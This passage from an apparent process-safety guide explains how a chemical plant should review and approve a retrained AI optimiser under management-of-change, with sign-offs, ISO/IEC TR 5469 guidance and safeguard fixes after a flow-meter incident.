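Plants use a procedure called management of change to review and approve alterations before they take effect. OSHA's process-safety standard requires this procedure at the sites it covers, but exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that meets the original design specification. A retrained optimiser should go through the full review because its behaviour may differ, even though someone could call it a replacement in kind because it has the same inputs, output and purpose. Rolling back to an earlier version also needs a review, but it may be shorter if the plant has already tested that version.

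For the reactor, four people might sign:

- **The optimiser's owner:** the version, settings and training data match the record, and the model has passed each stage.
- **A process-safety engineer:** the trip, limits and fallback still protect the reactor with this version.
- **The operations manager:** every shift has practised switching to the fallback.
- **The quality manager:** the laboratory has dealt with the quarantined product, and the sampling plan covers the trial.

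The vendor supplies evidence but shouldn't approve its own product. Each approval should cover one stage and expire on a fixed date, so that a trial within narrow limits doesn't become permanent without a decision. The record should include the model's hash, the excluded training data, the test results, the step-back conditions and any objections.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, offers a framework for this review, with sections on drift, simulated and physical testing, monitoring, and feedback from incidents. Its published summary describes three ways AI and safety functions can be combined: AI can be part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI can be used to design safety functions. The reactor's trip and optimiser are an example of the second.

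The report gives guidance, while its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. Until the new specification is final, a plant can use the technical report as a checklist but can't claim compliance with it.

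The same review should correct the safeguards that failed. For the flow-meter incident, engineers could add an alarm for disagreement between the meter and the tank level, and make the optimiser reject flows outside 6 to 11 cubic metres an hour. They could also limit the total rise in the jacket setpoint to 5 °C an hour. With a clean jacket, that limit would have held the contents to about 85 °C for the first hour. The limit should apply only to heating, so the optimiser can still cool the reactor quickly.

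The maintenance procedure needs a new step in which staff compare the range set in the DCS with that of the replacement meter before the optimiser uses the meter's reading. The next drill can then start with a wrongly scaled meter, and the observer can record whether the new alarm helps the operator switch to the fallback sooner.
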